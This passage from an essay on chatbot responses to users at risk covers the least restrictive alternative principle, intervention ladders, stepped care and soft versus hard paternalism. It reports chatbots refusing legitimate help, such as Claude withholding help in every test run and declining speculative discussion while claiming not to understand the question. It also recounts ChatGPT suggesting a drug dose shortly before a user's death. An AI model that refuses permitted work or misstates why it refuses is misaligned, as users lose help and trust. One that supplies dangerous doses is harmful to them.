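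Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, applies a similar idea to the content of a single reply. Lee's principle, Minimal Reattributive Sufficiency, concerns users who are upset and believe that getting something will fix it. The reply should contain the smallest cue that lets them see the cause of their distress differently, without contesting what they want. A larger cue would become an instruction, and people tend to resist instructions.

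To see how chatbots respond, Lee wrote three short scenarios. In each, the user says the day felt like dying, then says people treat them as past their prime at thirty, and finally asks for help winning respect through a luxury item, a famous partner, or weight loss with appetite suppressants and perhaps surgery. Lee ran each scenario 100 times on each of three models. All three usually told the user that what they wanted would not cure the distress. Claude 4.6 then withheld help with getting it in all 300 of its sessions, while GPT 5.4 went on to help in 274 and Grok 4.1 in 296.

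Lee criticizes both patterns because withholding all help treats the user's goal as illegitimate, while disapproving and then helping anyway lets the user take the shopping advice and ignore the disapproval. But the experiment only describes what the models do now. Lee did not test whether a minimal cue works better, and no real users took part. The threshold for effectiveness is also very low, since a cue succeeds if it leaves another way of seeing things open, whether or not the user adopts it. That threshold seems about right for someone who wants a designer bag but far too low for someone who may die tonight.

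A legal argument about drug questions supports a stricter version of the same idea. It starts from harm reduction, the public health approach of accepting that people use drugs and trying to make their use less dangerous. American courts have imposed duties on pharmacists that fit this approach, although the courts do not call it harm reduction. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), a pharmacy's computer warned that a customer was allergic to the drug her doctor had prescribed, and the pharmacist overrode the warning. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the pharmacy had a duty to warn her or her doctor, because it already had the information and a phone call would have been enough. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug if the customer is using it unreasonably fast.

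On this argument, a chatbot should refuse the clearly dangerous part of a request, answer the rest accurately and point the user towards care. The main example is Sam Nelson, a nineteen-year-old student who asked ChatGPT in May 2025 about taking a sedative on top of kratom, a plant-based drug. ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and then suggested a dose. He died hours later, and his parents have sued OpenAI. A chatbot that followed the pharmacists' rules would have refused to give a dose, explained that his nausea might be a sign of danger, and given him poison control's number. It would not have ended the conversation or refused to discuss drugs.

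Nobody has tested this proposal either. Its argument against blanket refusals is that people who cannot get an answer from a chatbot will ask friends or people on internet forums who know less. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have published data on how often leading chatbots refuse drug questions or where users turn afterwards. Under the proposal, companies would also keep as little data as possible and notice when a user's behaviour is becoming more dangerous. Those aims conflict when the behaviour escalates over several months, as Nelson's did.

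### The rule in formal terms

Each of these proposals limits how much a chatbot should do, but none says how to choose between two steps when the milder one protects less. For that, let p(s) stand for the expected protection of a step s, meaning the chance that it prevents a harm that would otherwise happen. Let r(s) stand for its restrictiveness, and t for the effectiveness threshold. The rule is then:

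**Among the steps for which p(s) ≥ t, choose the one with the lowest r(s).**

If two steps are equally restrictive, the more protective one is the obvious choice. If no step reaches the threshold, the rule can't be used to choose one, and the company needs either a fallback or better options.

The following example is invented. Nobody has measured these quantities, and restrictiveness has no agreed scale. The last column shows a rival rule, which multiplies protection by ten, subtracts restrictiveness and chooses the option with the highest score.

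| Step | Protection | Restrictiveness | 10 × protection − restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline details | 0.30 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Guided conversation | 0.55 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Notice to a contact | 0.65 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Police | 0.70 | 9 | −2.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 rules out the helpline details, and the least restrictive step left is the guided conversation. A threshold of 0.6 also rules out the conversation, so the rule selects the notice to a contact. The weighing rule selects the conversation in both cases because it does not use a threshold.

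The threshold rule places no limit on how restrictive the chosen option can be. When t rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the user gains 0.10 in protection, but restrictiveness more than doubles, from 2 to 5. The rule would still select the notice if its restrictiveness were 8. Under the weighing rule, restrictiveness lowers an option's score, so at a weight of ten the extra protection adds only 1 point while the extra restrictiveness subtracts 3. But the weighing rule sets no minimum level of protection. If the weight were three, even the helpline would score below zero and the best option would be to do nothing, however inadequate that was.

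Both rules therefore depend on a value judgement. Someone has to choose t for the threshold rule and the weight for the weighing rule. The weight would have to exceed 30 for the notice to rank above the conversation, and 80 for the police to rank above the notice. In European human rights law, the threshold rule corresponds to the test of necessity, and the weighing rule is closer to the final test, of whether the burden is excessive. A sensible policy could use both rules by discarding the steps that protect too little, choosing the least restrictive of the rest, and then checking that its benefit justifies the burden on the user.

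Some American wording sets the threshold very high, as the Mental Capacity Act does by requiring equal effectiveness. FindLaw (2025) reproduces a federal rule requiring doctors in psychiatric facilities to order the least restrictive emergency intervention that is "most likely" to work. Read literally, this means a step must protect as well as the best one available. In the example, the threshold would be 0.70, so only the police would qualify.

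The threshold should also depend on how much danger the user is in. Suppose q is the chance of serious harm if nobody acts, and a is the highest remaining risk the company will accept. A step with protection p leaves a risk of q × (1 − p), so it is adequate only if p is at least 1 − a/q. Again with invented numbers, let a be 2 in 100. For a user whose risk is 4 in 100, p must be at least 0.5, and the lightest adequate step is the conversation. At 5 in 100, p must be at least 0.6, and the lightest adequate step is the notice. At 10 in 100, p must be at least 0.8, and none of the four steps is adequate.

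A small change in the estimated risk can thus lead to a much more restrictive step. Nobody can tell a risk of 4 in 100 from one of 5 in 100 after reading a few messages, which is a good reason not to let a formula make the decision. The formula is still useful for working out what a company must have assumed if it says a particular step was necessary.

### The intervention ladder

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007) introduced a model of such a graduated response for government policy, called the "intervention ladder". Its eight rungs run from leaving people alone to removing their choice, and higher rungs require stronger justification. The first two columns below give the Council's rungs and examples. The third suggests rough equivalents for a chatbot.

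| Rung | Example from public health | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing, or monitor | Watching a trend without acting | Continuing the conversation as normal |
| Provide information | Campaigns to eat more fruit and vegetables | A helpline banner |
| Enable choice | A programme to help people stop smoking | A safety plan, or the option to name a trusted contact |
| Change the default | A healthier side dish as standard | Stricter settings that adults can remove by proving their age |
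| Offer incentives | Tax breaks on bicycles | None that is obvious |
| Impose disincentives | Taxes on cigarettes | None that is obvious |
| Restrict choice | Removing unhealthy ingredients from food | A refusal to describe methods of self-harm |
| Eliminate choice | Compulsory isolation of infectious patients | A ban from the service |

The Council combines the two formal rules without distinguishing between them. It says that policymakers should look for the least intrusive way to achieve their goals, which is close to the threshold rule, and that they should weigh the benefits of a rung against the loss of freedom. It does not say which takes priority when they lead to different rungs, and it calls the ladder "not a formulaic device".

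Doing nothing, the bottom rung of the ladder, also needs a justification. The Council's example is a government that chooses not to set speed limits, a decision that would kill people. Likewise, a company that lets its chatbot carry on as normal with a suicidal user has made a choice and has to be able to defend it.

The ladder applies only partly to chatbots. It ranks policies by how far they limit choice, but notifying a relative or referring a user to the police mainly takes away privacy, so neither has a natural place on it. Critics also dispute its ordering. *Snakes and ladders* argues that the ladder is likely to produce poor decisions, and *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that it counts every intervention as a loss of autonomy, although some increase it.

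### Starting at the bottom or at the level of risk

Psychiatry has a model for individual patients called stepped care, in which most begin with the least restrictive treatment likely to benefit them significantly. Staff monitor the results and move patients to something more intensive if the treatment does not work. For depression or anxiety, the steps might be a self-help book, an hour or two of guidance, about six hours of individual therapy, and then about sixteen. *A Stepped Care Approach Suicide prevention* (2024) describes a version for suicide prevention, developed by Jobes, that aims to be "least-restrictive" and cost-effective.

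In stepped care, "restrictive" often has a different meaning. Where therapists are scarce, the least restrictive treatment is usually the one that takes the least of their time. Sixteen hours of therapy is intensive, but it does not limit what a willing patient can do, know or keep private. So evidence about stepped care can help show whether people should start with less intensive treatment and move up, but not how much liberty they should lose as they do.

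Moving up one step at a time can be too slow when the harm is irreversible. In bulimia treatment, patients have spent eight weeks on the first step, a self-help manual, before anyone reviewed their progress. A chatbot can move through the steps faster, but a user who has decided to die within the hour could still die before the third. This would be a decisive reason to reject the principle if it required companies to try every mild response before a strong one.

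The principle does not require inadequate steps, such as a helpline banner for someone in immediate danger, because the threshold rules them out before the remaining steps are ranked by restrictiveness. Under federal guidance on restraint and seclusion, staff in American hospitals likewise do not always have to try milder measures, but they must determine that these would not protect anyone. Michigan law, as given in the state's *Seclusion and Restraint*, seems to require less, since it permits restraint once staff have "considered" milder interventions. The federal version is the better model for a chatbot company, because a company could easily claim to have considered milder steps.

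Stepped care usually allows some patients to start above the lowest step. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update on Clinical Guidelines* says that patients start at the least intensive step shown to work for their illness, but that those with severe, high-risk episodes start higher. It distinguishes this from stratified care, in which clinicians match each patient's first treatment to the severity and complexity of the case.

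Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, compared the two approaches in four English therapy services. They randomly assigned 30 clinicians, who assessed 951 patients in total. Half of the clinicians followed the usual stepped approach, and half used a program that predicted each patient's chance of recovery and recommended starting with either low-intensity or high-intensity treatment. Among patients with significant symptoms of depression at the start, 52.3% of those whose clinicians used the program improved to the required standard, compared with 45.1% of those in the stepped group.

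This is some support for starting at the right level, but it does not fit the theory neatly. The researchers had expected the benefit to come from complex cases that went straight to intensive therapy. The difference in those cases was not statistically significant (39.4% against 33.8%), while in standard cases it was clear (58.3% against 48.3%). Patients in the matched group were also about twice as likely to receive high-intensity treatment (57% against 29%), so part of the gain may have come from more therapy. Above all, these services do not accept people at acute risk of suicide, so the trial did not include the people for whom the choice matters most.

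*Stratified Stepped-Care for Reducing Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm in Youth* (Asarnow, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a group much closer to the chatbot case, young people with recent suicidal behaviour or active suicidal thoughts. The trial tested the effect of a health system adding care that becomes more intensive as assessed risk increases. Asarnow called the results promising in UCLA Health's *tailored treatment approach shows promise reducing suicide*. The approach matches the first step to the young person's risk and allows later movement between steps, and a chatbot needs to do both.

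At least one AI system, Anian, already matches its response to the level of risk in what a user says (*A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*, 2026). "I feel down today" counts as low risk and gets a light check-in or a short exercise. "I feel I may lose control" counts as moderate risk, so the system stops generating ordinary replies, uses a fixed safety script and recommends support from a professional or someone the user trusts.

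Anian also illustrates the drawback of a matched start, which is that it depends entirely on the match being right. Losing control could mean suicide, violence, a panic attack or an argument with a landlord. A community helper would ask which, and the answer would take one message. A direct question is therefore often the best reply to the worry about speed, because it barely restricts the user, takes seconds and may reveal that they need something much stronger. But asking should not delay a response to someone who has already described an immediate plan.

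### Moving up, moving down and ending a step

A user's risk can change within minutes, so choosing where to start is only the first decision. None of the three proposals gives full rules for what to do next, but stepped care and the hospital rules contain most of what is needed.

A company should move to a stronger step when the current one no longer meets the threshold, for example because the user discloses something new, such as a time or a method, or because the step has visibly failed. It should then choose again from the whole list instead of automatically taking the next step up. In the invented example, when a user's risk rises from 4 to 6.5 in 100, the company goes straight from the conversation to the police, because notifying a contact would no longer be enough. But dismissing a banner or refusing to call a helpline does not in itself raise a user's risk. If refusing triggered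 a stronger step, users would learn that it was safest to pretend to agree.

More restrictive steps should require stronger evidence. An automated classifier is good enough to trigger a banner, because a false alarm does little harm. A person should read the context before the company notifies a relative or refers the user to the police, and someone should record why milder steps would not have been adequate. The company should also warn the user before it contacts anyone, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, unless it has a specific reason to think the warning would increase the danger.

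Easing restrictions needs its own rule, because institutions tend to leave them in place, as Saint Elizabeths did with James Covington. American hospitals must end restraint or seclusion at the earliest possible time, even if the doctor's order allows longer. A chatbot company could likewise let a stricter setting lapse unless someone finds a current reason to continue it. The user should not have to prove that they are safe. But a person in crisis may say they feel better just to be left alone, and risk can return within hours, so the company could drop the more intrusive measures first and keep a light check-in going for a while.

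A step should end when it has served its purpose. If the company paused an account, it should restore access and tell the user what happened and why. If a reviewer read a conversation, the company should remove the flag and keep the record no longer than the safety purpose requires. Otherwise a single bad night could affect how the system treats the user for years.

A company cannot undo some steps, because it cannot make a contact forget what they were told or recall police officers who are already at the door. The user's only protection is then the company's decision about whether to act, so these steps should require the strongest evidence. If the company is unsure and there is still time, it should prefer a step it can reverse.

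## Soft and hard paternalism

A company that follows the least restrictive alternative principle still needs a good reason to interfere. When a user threatens someone else, the reason is to protect that person, but when only the user is in danger, the reason has to be the user's own good. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough when the user is a competent adult who wants to be left alone.

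The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, only because one believes the person will be better off. A protective step that a chatbot company takes only to avoid a lawsuit is therefore not paternalistic, and neither is a message to a trusted contact whom the user named for that purpose. Refusals are harder to classify. The encyclopedia counts withholding information as interference if the person has a right to it, and it is not obvious that anyone has a right to an answer from a particular chatbot.

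Hard paternalists think interference can be right even when a person's choice is informed, voluntary and competent. Soft paternalists accept interference only when the choice lacks at least one of these qualities.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's standard

The standard example comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought the official could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if harm is possible rather than certain, Mill thought the official should warn the man and let him go, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

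He reasoned the same way about poisons. The law could require a warning label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far, because some people with a legitimate use could not get a certificate and the rest would have to pay for one.

The American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg developed these remarks into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He thought that a state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it needs to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. He used the label "soft paternalism" reluctantly, because he thought the view was hardly paternalism at all. It protects people from choices that are not really theirs and does not stop them from acting on their own bad judgement.

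Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, summarises Feinberg's list of things that can make a choice less than fully voluntary: coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning, and a lack of careful thought. Hardly any real decision is free of all of these. Feinberg therefore asked only that a choice be voluntary enough, and let the standard vary with the circumstances. A bad headache might make someone unfit to sign a contract, but not to decide whether to take an aspirin.

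The standard rises with the severity and likelihood of the harm. If a man puts cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, nobody may stop him by force, though it would be kind to tell him. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, an onlooker must step in to find out whether he knows what he is doing. If he fully understands and still wants to go ahead, the onlooker has no further right to use force.

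The standard also rises when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can later correct a mistake about whether the person really chose it. It does not rise just because other people think the person's goal is foolish. Feinberg saw raising it for that reason as a compromise with hard paternalism, because it would bring other people's values into a test that is supposed to be about the chooser's. He did accept that someone who does not know of a safer way to reach the same goal is choosing less voluntarily than it seems. Others should tell them about the safer way, but they may still choose the dangerous one.

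This reasoning can also justify a brief delay. A police officer who sees a man about to chop off his own hand may stop him by force, because hardly anyone in their right mind would choose to do that. Someone must then establish whether this man is in his right mind. Feinberg did not want the man to have to prove his own sanity, or the inquiry to judge whether his plan was wise. He treated suicide differently, because he thought people kill themselves for such varied reasons that the intention alone creates no presumption either way about their state of mind. In that case, the delay is justified because death is so grave and final.

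### Conly and predictable error

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that competent adults need protection from their own choices much more often than Feinberg allowed. She wants governments to ban cigarettes, limit restaurant portions and control how much debt people can run up.

Conly argues that we value people's liberty to run their own lives because we think they are good at working out how to get what they want. Psychologists and behavioural economists have shown that competent people often make predictable mistakes about this. Explaining a mistake doesn't reliably stop people from making it. Most smokers probably wish they did not smoke, and education and high prices have reduced smoking somewhat, but about 20% of American adults still smoked when Conly was writing. She concludes that the state should sometimes remove an option altogether, provided that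 people gain more than they lose.

Conly's simplest case is a man about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If she told him what it was and he refused to believe her, she would still pull the glass away. Feinberg would have agreed. He discussed a diner who stubbornly refuses to believe that his salt is poison, and thought that letting him die would be an odd way to respect his autonomy. They disagree about the smoker who accepts the facts and keeps smoking. Feinberg could allow that choice if the smoker really understood the risk, whereas Conly would prevent it.

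Her position is hard in Feinberg's sense, but it is limited to correcting people's choice of means, because she wants to help them reach their own goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this weak paternalism, while a strong paternalist would also correct people's ends. A weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps from a window expecting to float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may restrain someone who jumps because they think it is important to be spontaneous.

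### The other meaning of "soft"

Many writers call paternalism "soft" when its methods are gentle, whatever the state of the person affected. This usage fits the tradition of the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, who call their view libertarian paternalism. They recommend nudges, which by their definition must leave financial incentives largely unchanged. For example, an employer might enrol all its staff in a pension plan and let them opt out, or a school cafeteria might put healthier food at eye level.

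Conly thinks nudges are "the worst of both worlds" because they work on people's biases instead of their reason, which shows little respect for rational choice, and they leave the bad option open, so people still take it.

The two distinctions cross, as these chatbot examples show.

| | Choice not voluntary enough | Choice voluntary enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Gentle step** | A helpline banner for someone who is panicking | Repeatedly steering an adult away from a plan they have thought through |
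| **Forceful step** | An emergency call for a delirious user who has taken an overdose | Telling a relative about a competent adult's dangerous hobby |

Soft paternalism covers the left-hand column in Feinberg's sense and the top row in the sense that refers to methods. A company that used only mild prompts could therefore still be a hard paternalist in Feinberg's sense, if it used them to wear down users who understood the risks and had made up their minds. Calling an ambulance can be soft paternalism in his sense, even though it isn't gentle. Feinberg's sense is more useful here because the idea of restrictiveness already captures how gentle or forceful a step is.

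### What each view makes of the principle

For a soft paternalist, the company has to answer two questions in order. It must first ask whether the user's choice is voluntary enough, and only if the answer is no, or if nobody knows yet, does it look for the least restrictive step that would work. Let v stand for how voluntary the choice is and v* for the standard it has to meet, which rises with the gravity, likelihood and irreversibility of the harm. The rule is then:

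**If v ≥ v\*, do not interfere. If v < v\*, or v is unknown, use the least restrictive step that meets the effectiveness threshold.**

Feinberg doubted that anyone could put numbers on voluntariness, so the formula only shows the order of the questions. That order affects which steps count as effective. The soft paternalist wants to prevent harm that the user has not really chosen, so supplying a missing fact or asking a direct question can be fully effective even if the user then goes ahead. The interference also has to stop once the choice proves voluntary, however dangerous it is.

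English law does not consistently follow soft paternalism. The Mental Capacity Act fits it, but mental health law also allows the detention of patients with full capacity for their own protection, which is hard paternalism.

A hard paternalist can skip the first question, which leaves the least restrictive alternative principle as the main protection for the user's freedom. Conly sets a slightly different limit, weighing benefits against drawbacks, as the weighing rule does, and asking whether any extra protection justifies the drawbacks it brings. Both limits depend heavily on estimating protection and restrictiveness correctly. If a soft paternalist company overestimates how much good a refusal does, a competent user can still object that the choice was theirs. Under Conly's rule, the same user would have to show that the company's estimate was wrong.

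### A dangerous fast

Suppose a 40-year-old woman asks a chatbot to plan a three-week water fast. A fast that long can disturb the body's electrolytes enough to affect the heart, and starting to eat again can also be dangerous.

Feinberg's standard would be high, because the harm could be fatal. The chatbot should explain the risks and ask about her health, her medicines and any history of eating disorders. It should also ask why she wants to fast, since there may be a safer way to achieve her goal. If she mistakenly believes that fasting will cure an illness that needs treatment, a soft paternalist could refuse to provide the plan while she still believes it. But if she understands all this and wants to fast for religious reasons, the soft paternalist must let her, and the chatbot could tell her how to reduce the danger and which symptoms mean she should stop.

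The company might still decline to help, as a friend might. It could say that it did not want to be involved, but it could not claim to be protecting her from a choice she had not really made. Mill would have been wary of stopping others from advising her, since he thought people must be free to give advice about anything a person is free to do. He was unsure only about advisers who make a living by promoting something society considers harmful. That doubt might apply to an app that sells extreme fasting plans, but it hardly applies to a general chatbot whose company earns the same subscription fee whether or not she fasts.

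On Conly's approach, the woman's purpose matters even more. If she wants to be healthier, the fast is probably a poor means to her own end, and refusing the plan might do more good than harm. If she is fasting as an act of devotion, it is much less clear that she has made a mistake. A strong paternalist could object to the devotion itself. Even then, telling her family would be hard to justify. She would lose privacy and perhaps stop confiding in anyone, and relatives cannot easily make an adult eat.

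### Acute despair

Suppose a man writes at midnight that his wife has left him, that he has what he needs to kill himself, and that he sees no point in waiting for morning. Both views support stepping in. The harm is irreversible and seems imminent, so Feinberg's standard is at its highest, and a man in this state may also fall under Mill's exception for people too agitated to reflect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an argument from consent. We know we are all subject to depression, so we might all agree in advance to short interventions to find out whether it caused a suicide attempt.

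Soft and hard paternalists disagree about what to do if the man's choice turns out to be voluntary. A soft paternalist then has to stop interfering, and Feinberg thought that even a severely depressed person could choose voluntarily. His main example was *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, a 1972 British television play about Ken Harrison, a sculptor paralysed from the neck down in a car accident. Harrison wants to leave hospital, knowing that he will die within about a week without treatment. His doctor says he is too depressed to decide. Harrison replies that he would be insane if he were not depressed. A judge questions him, finds that he is in full control of his mind and orders his release.

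Feinberg objected that the doctor took the wish to die as proof of an unbalanced mind, so no evidence about Harrison's mind could count in Harrison's favour. He thought the way to find out whether depression has distorted someone's judgement is to talk to them and see whether they understand their situation and reason coherently about it.

Harrison had thought about his decision for six months, while the man at midnight has had perhaps a few hours. That difference justifies a delay on Feinberg's own terms. A chatbot also cannot hold anything like Harrison's hearing, which is a problem for soft paternalism. If the company treats the man's state of mind as permanently uncertain, its temporary intervention never ends and becomes hard paternalism in practice. To avoid this, the company would have to leave the assessment to a doctor or crisis worker.

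A hard paternalist does not face this difficulty, because the man's life can be worth protecting even if he passes every test. The psychiatrist who supported Harrison's right to decide also thought he had made the wrong decision. Harrison admitted that he might become happy in his new life, but he did not want to become the person who would be happy with it. A hard paternalist could reasonably reply that people in despair often cannot imagine recovering, and that others should correct this predictable error.

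### Assisted dying where it is legal

The third user is a woman with terminal cancer who lives where assisted dying is legal. She asks who qualifies, how to apply and what an assisted death is like.

Death is irreversible, so Feinberg would never set a low standard for choosing it. But he thought death may do little harm to someone with an incurable illness and terrible pain, so the standard could be much lower for her than for a depressed young person. She is also asking about a legal process. If doctors in that process check that applicants are making a free and informed choice, the chatbot does not have to settle whether she is making one before it answers. It can explain the rules, mention palliative care and ask how she is coping. If it reacted to the word "dying" with only a helpline number, it would repeat the mistake of Harrison's doctor and treat the content of her request as evidence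 that she was incapable of making it.

A request for a way to end her life at home tonight would be different, because she would be bypassing the checks that make it reasonable to answer the first question. The chatbot could not replace those checks.

Conly's argument gives little support for withholding information from this woman. If her aim is to avoid a painful last month, assisted dying may be a sensible means to it. Gerald Dworkin's review of *Against Autonomy* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists people like her as difficult cases for Conly, along with Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions and cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. None of them seems confused about how to stay healthy; they care more about something else. A strong paternalist who thought a longer life was always better could try to change this woman's mind, but would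 be relying on a view about what makes a life good rather than on evidence of bad reasoning.

Suppose she applies and then tells the chatbot, frightened and not making much sense, that she wants to live after all. Feinberg discussed a similar case from an American hospital. A 59-year-old farmer with a broken neck had clearly refused any further use of a ventilator. Later, short of oxygen and confused, he asked for one, and his sons insisted that the doctors follow his earlier decision. Feinberg thought the doctors should connect the ventilator. If that was a mistake, they could act differently next time, but if they refused, he would die. A company could follow the same rule by requiring much less evidence of clear thinking when a user asks for help to stay alive.

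### Does soft paternalism stretch "involuntary"?

A soft paternalist can most easily justify stopping someone by finding a defect in their choice, and critics say Feinberg made such defects too easy to find. Conly objects that his account treats many acts as involuntary even though people do them willingly, while not thinking very clearly. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope argues that Feinberg widened soft paternalism until it covered restrictions that are really hard paternalism.

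Feinberg's treatment of heroin gives the critics some support. He imagined a man who knows that the drug is addictive and may kill him. Feinberg thought this knowledge might not be enough if it was only a "dim cognitive awareness", and suggested that the man might first talk to people in the late stages of addiction. Very few choices are made with such vivid understanding. Conly makes a similar point about motorcyclists who know that riding without a helmet is dangerous but cannot really picture the injury. She says that most people "sort of know" the risks they take, and that no neutral test separates them from people who know in the fullest sense.

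Feinberg had two replies. The first was that the higher standard applies only where the harm is grave, so it does not make every careless decision involuntary. The second was to separate mistakes of fact from mistakes of value. If someone has switched the labels on the salt and the arsenic, the diner has not chosen to eat poison. But if a man chooses badly because he has trouble deciding what matters to him, the choice is still his. This distinction works well for the poison case but is less helpful for someone who knows the statistics and feels sure that they will be the exception.

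Arneson has a more basic objection. On Feinberg's view, whether interference is justified can depend on whether a choice falls just above or just below the line for voluntariness, and Arneson doubts that voluntariness is important enough to decide this. An unlucky person can make a series of perfectly voluntary choices that all end in disaster. Arneson also describes hard anti-paternalism, which goes further than Feinberg and protects any choice that a competent adult makes without coercion, even a rash one. A man who races his car in fog on impulse may be acting in character, and may like being that sort of person. On this view, a sovereign individual shouldn't have to be well informed and calm, since countries are allowed to govern themselves on the basis of delusions.

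Chatbot companies have good reason to take the stretching objection seriously, because anyone who discusses a dangerous plan late at night is likely to sound tired or upset, and a cautious reviewer could call almost any such choice involuntary. The soft view restrains a company only if the company sometimes concludes that a user understands the risk and is free to take it.

### Does hard paternalism have a stopping point?

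Conly accepts that her argument has no natural boundary. People are rational and informed to different degrees, so in her view any sharp line would be artificial. She would have the state hold back when the burdens of interfering, including psychological and social ones, are too great.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin objects that Conly treats liberty as one good among others, to be traded for health or a longer life, whereas Mill thought that directing one's own life was part of what makes it good. He also asks how her approach could explain competent patients' absolute right to refuse treatment, since some of them will harm themselves by refusing. Dworkin argues against punishing imprudent people because they have not wronged anyone. That argument has some force against banning users from a chatbot as a penalty for endangering themselves, though a company could say that it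 was ending a harmful conversation, not punishing anyone.

Sunstein accepts Conly's emphasis on consequences but argues, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Nanny State's #1 Fan* (2013), that a full count of costs and benefits will generally favour approaches that preserve choice. Coercive rules treat people alike, even though one person may eat a lot because of weak willpower and another because they love food. On this view paternalism has a stopping point, but where it lies depends on facts about the people affected, and a company that has read a few messages from a stranger knows few of those facts.

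Arneson defends the hard view by arguing that interferences with freedom vary enormously. A seat belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important decision are both paternalistic, but the seat belt law restricts drivers very little and may save their lives. He considers it fanatical to rule out both on the same principle. He tests this on laws that make people wear bright red in the woods during the hunting season. Feinberg would defend such a law by citing the cost to public hospitals, the distress of hunters who shoot somebody, and walkers who had not thought about the danger. Arneson thinks the law would be sensible even if everyone knew the risk, insurance covered the costs and the hunters felt no guilt, because it would save reckless people from being shot.

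That is a good argument for some hard paternalism, especially when the intervention is minor and the danger is great. It supports making a competent user read a message before getting information about a dangerous fast. It gives much less support to calling the police, which burdens the user far more than a red jacket burdens a walker.

Conly wants a democratically elected government to do the interfering, through general laws. She thinks it would be chaotic and inefficient for individuals to interfere in each other's lives. Her argument therefore supports public rules for chatbots better than it supports a company's private judgement about a particular user. Voters can remove a government that bans too much, but a chatbot's users can only stop using it, and they may not know that it has withheld anything.

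### Where writers on AI and the companies stand

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to define when an AI system really assists someone. They distinguish assistance from several kinds of failure, including coercion, deception and unjustified paternalism, and the word "unjustified" leaves room for justified paternalism. Their model is based on the capability approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be.

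In the model, a person has resources x, personal characteristics c and social conditions s. They choose a way f of using their resources, which gives them a set of activities and states of being:

**b = f(x; s, c)**

The person's freedom, Q, consists of every b they could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them. Information is a resource, so withholding it can shrink Q even when nobody physically stops the person from acting. London and Heidari tie assistance to the plans and projects that matter to the person, so a refusal that blocks a plan central to someone's life would be a greater loss than one that leaves idle curiosity less satisfied.

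They also reject the idea that everything in a life can be measured on a single scale of value. They therefore differ somewhat from Conly, whose method needs such a scale to compare liberty with health. They do not fully agree with Feinberg either, because they hold that people are entitled to a basic minimum in several separate areas of life, and a system that deferred to a user's every wish could leave that user below the minimum.

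Some users think chatbots already interfere too much. *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses Claude of "epistemic paternalism", by which the author means refusing to discuss ideas it has judged illegitimate. The author found that when a conversation moved from mainstream science to speculation, Claude might refuse to continue and then claim not to understand the question, but might answer it in a new chat. The author accepted limits on help with violence and other concrete dangers, and wanted Claude to raise objections and keep talking. One commenter tried to reproduce the problem by switching the conversation from growing peppers to why the chemist Kary Mullis believed in astrology, and had a good conversation.

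Two people's experiences cannot show how common such refusals are. But if they happen as described, they are hard to defend on either view. Talking about astrology is not dangerous, so a soft paternalist has nothing to prevent, and a hard paternalist would have to find some benefit that outweighed the annoyance. Refusing is easier to defend when a user is losing touch with reality, because the discussion may make them worse. Even then, honest disagreement restricts the user less than refusing does and may help more.

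The companies' written policies on adults' risky choices take a mixed position. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a statement of how it wants the model to behave and why. When someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude is to weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy, and should generally lean towards autonomy. This gives the woman planning a fast a good chance of an answer. Feinberg would not have weighed the two at all once he was satisfied that her choice was voluntary enough, so the constitution's position is not quite his. Arneson's term "weak right", meaning a right that other reasons can sometimes outweigh, fairly describes what the constitution gives her.

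The late 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, stated that the company aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It was much stricter about self-harm, which the model must not encourage or enable. The ban on enabling self-harm applies whether or not the user has thought the decision through, so a hard paternalist could endorse it. A soft paternalist could endorse it too, arguing that a chatbot cannot reliably recognise the rare user in Ken Harrison's position and cannot undo a mistake about the others.

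## Monitoring conversations and reporting users to the police

The argument about paternalism hardly applies when a user might attack someone else, because the victim has not accepted the risk. Almost everyone agrees that a company may interfere in that case. People disagree about how sure the company must be before it calls the police, and about how closely it may monitor everyone's conversations to find the few dangerous ones.

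### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an eighteen-year-old killed eight people, most of them at the secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal, the attacker had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police.

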